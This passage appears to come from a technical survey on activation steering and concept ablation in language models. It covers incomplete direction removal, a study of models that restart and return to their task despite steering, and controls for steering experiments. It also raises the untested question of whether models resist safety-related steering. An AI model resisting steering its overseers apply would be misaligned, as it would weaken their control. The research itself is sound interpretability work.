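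An attempt to remove a concept can fail even if later layers don't restore it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that deleting the one direction a classifier uses doesn't delete everything the classifier could have used. Researchers should therefore train a new classifier at the same layer before they draw conclusions from an unchanged output. If the new classifier still detects the concept, the removal was already incomplete at that layer.

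*Centered Ablation* (2026) studies removing a direction after the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix remain. Removal there can still do too little or make the output collapse, even though there are no later heads or MLPs to cause either failure. Part of the problem, as with zero ablation, is that zero isn't a neutral value. If harmful requests average −1 along a direction and harmless ones average −4, setting the component to zero moves a harmful request further from the harmless ones, when the experimenter wanted to move it closer.

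### Recovery through generated text

A steered model can also return to its task by reading what it has already written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate probability, and added the direction of an unrelated SAE latent at every generated token. When steered with a latent for body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing and sitting. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering continued.

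The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. They set each latent's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, and had another language model divide the answers into attempts wherever the text explicitly started over. Of 4,877 answers from Llama-3.3-70B, 7.4% contained a restart, and 3.8% both contained a restart and scored higher on the last attempt than on the first. None of 7,892 unsteered answers from all the models tested contained a restart.

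The rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and in the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Only the largest model restarted often, but the five also differ in architecture and training, so McKenzie and colleagues don't attribute the difference to size. The measure also misses cases where a model drifts back to the topic without saying so.

Restarts don't depend on SAE latents. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a restart rate of 3.6%. Recovery was most common at a steering strength a little below the calibrated level, because weaker steering gave the model less to correct and stronger steering made the text repetitive.

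To find out what produces the restarts, the researchers compared activations on correctly matched questions and answers with those on shuffled pairs. They found 26 latents whose activity differed. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, a drop of 25%, and the share of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%.

Zeroing 26 random latents with similar activity didn't lower the recovery rate, which rose slightly to 4.2%. On 20 new questions, removing the original latents reduced recoveries by 30 to 45%, so the effect isn't specific to the questions used to find them. But most restarts still happened after the removal, and only about half of the latents were more active on off-topic text. Removing either half had about the same effect, which doesn't fit the idea that all 26 detect off-topic text.

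A further control separates restarting an answer from staying on topic afterward. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and succeeded in about 95% of those. The steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of comparable cases and succeeded in about half of those. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and ongoing steering makes recovery harder.

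The other control tested whether the on-topic text after a restart keeps the model on topic. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 with no text before them, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 in the natural recoveries. Ordinary on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from some internal resistance to the vector, or the correction might be a better reminder of the task than the passage. The comparison also favors the natural recoveries because the researchers selected those 447 answers for having improved.

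This kind of recovery differs from compensation within a forward pass, where later layers react to the altered stream before the model has produced a token, and freezing their outputs removes the reaction. A restart takes many passes. The vector changes some tokens, which become part of the input, and the model responds to them as it would to any other text. The unsteered model restarted with no vector in its activations, so its later layers had nothing to compensate for.

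A model could therefore recover in its written answer without compensating within a pass, or compensate without recovering. To measure compensation alone, an experimenter has to hold the text fixed and look at the next-token logits. The complete answer matters more to someone who wants to control a model's behavior. McKenzie and colleagues found that an instruction to stop and get back on track raised Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. They haven't tested whether models resist safety-related steering in the same way.

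### Controls for a steering study

A strength sweep should include positive and negative values, zero, and enough points to distinguish a shallow slope from a threshold. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a run at zero strength to check whether the steering software itself changes the output. Each strength should be a fraction of the stream's length. The sweep should also measure the text's coherence and the model's performance on unrelated tasks, because an effect that appears only once the text breaks down is of little use.

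Random directions of the same length show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. But a vector can have a larger effect than a random direction without being specific to its task. In Shih and colleagues' Qwen experiment, the vector for changing verbs to the past tense had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random direction, but a vector for a different task had an effect of 0.67. In Llama, the right vector reached 0.82, and no comparison direction had an effect above 0.09. A study therefore needs to test vectors for other concepts as well as random ones.

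When steering has no effect, testing one layer at a time is the only way to tell whether the cause is the vector or the layer where it was added. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) finds that the best layer depends heavily on the concept, so a study that uses the same layer for every concept can make steering look unreliable. Each layer also needs its own strength sweep. Steering several layers at once can't separate the two causes. It may overcome correction by later layers, but it also adds more steering in total, and *First-Order Steering* (2026) found that whether it helps depends on the model.

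Freezing later layers is the only one of these controls that tests directly for compensation. The experimenter should do it on fixed text and report the effects with and without freezing separately, because their ratio is meaningless when the frozen effect is close to zero. Repeating the test with random vectors shows whether any opposition from later layers is specific to the concept, and unfreezing later components one group at a time shows where it comes from.
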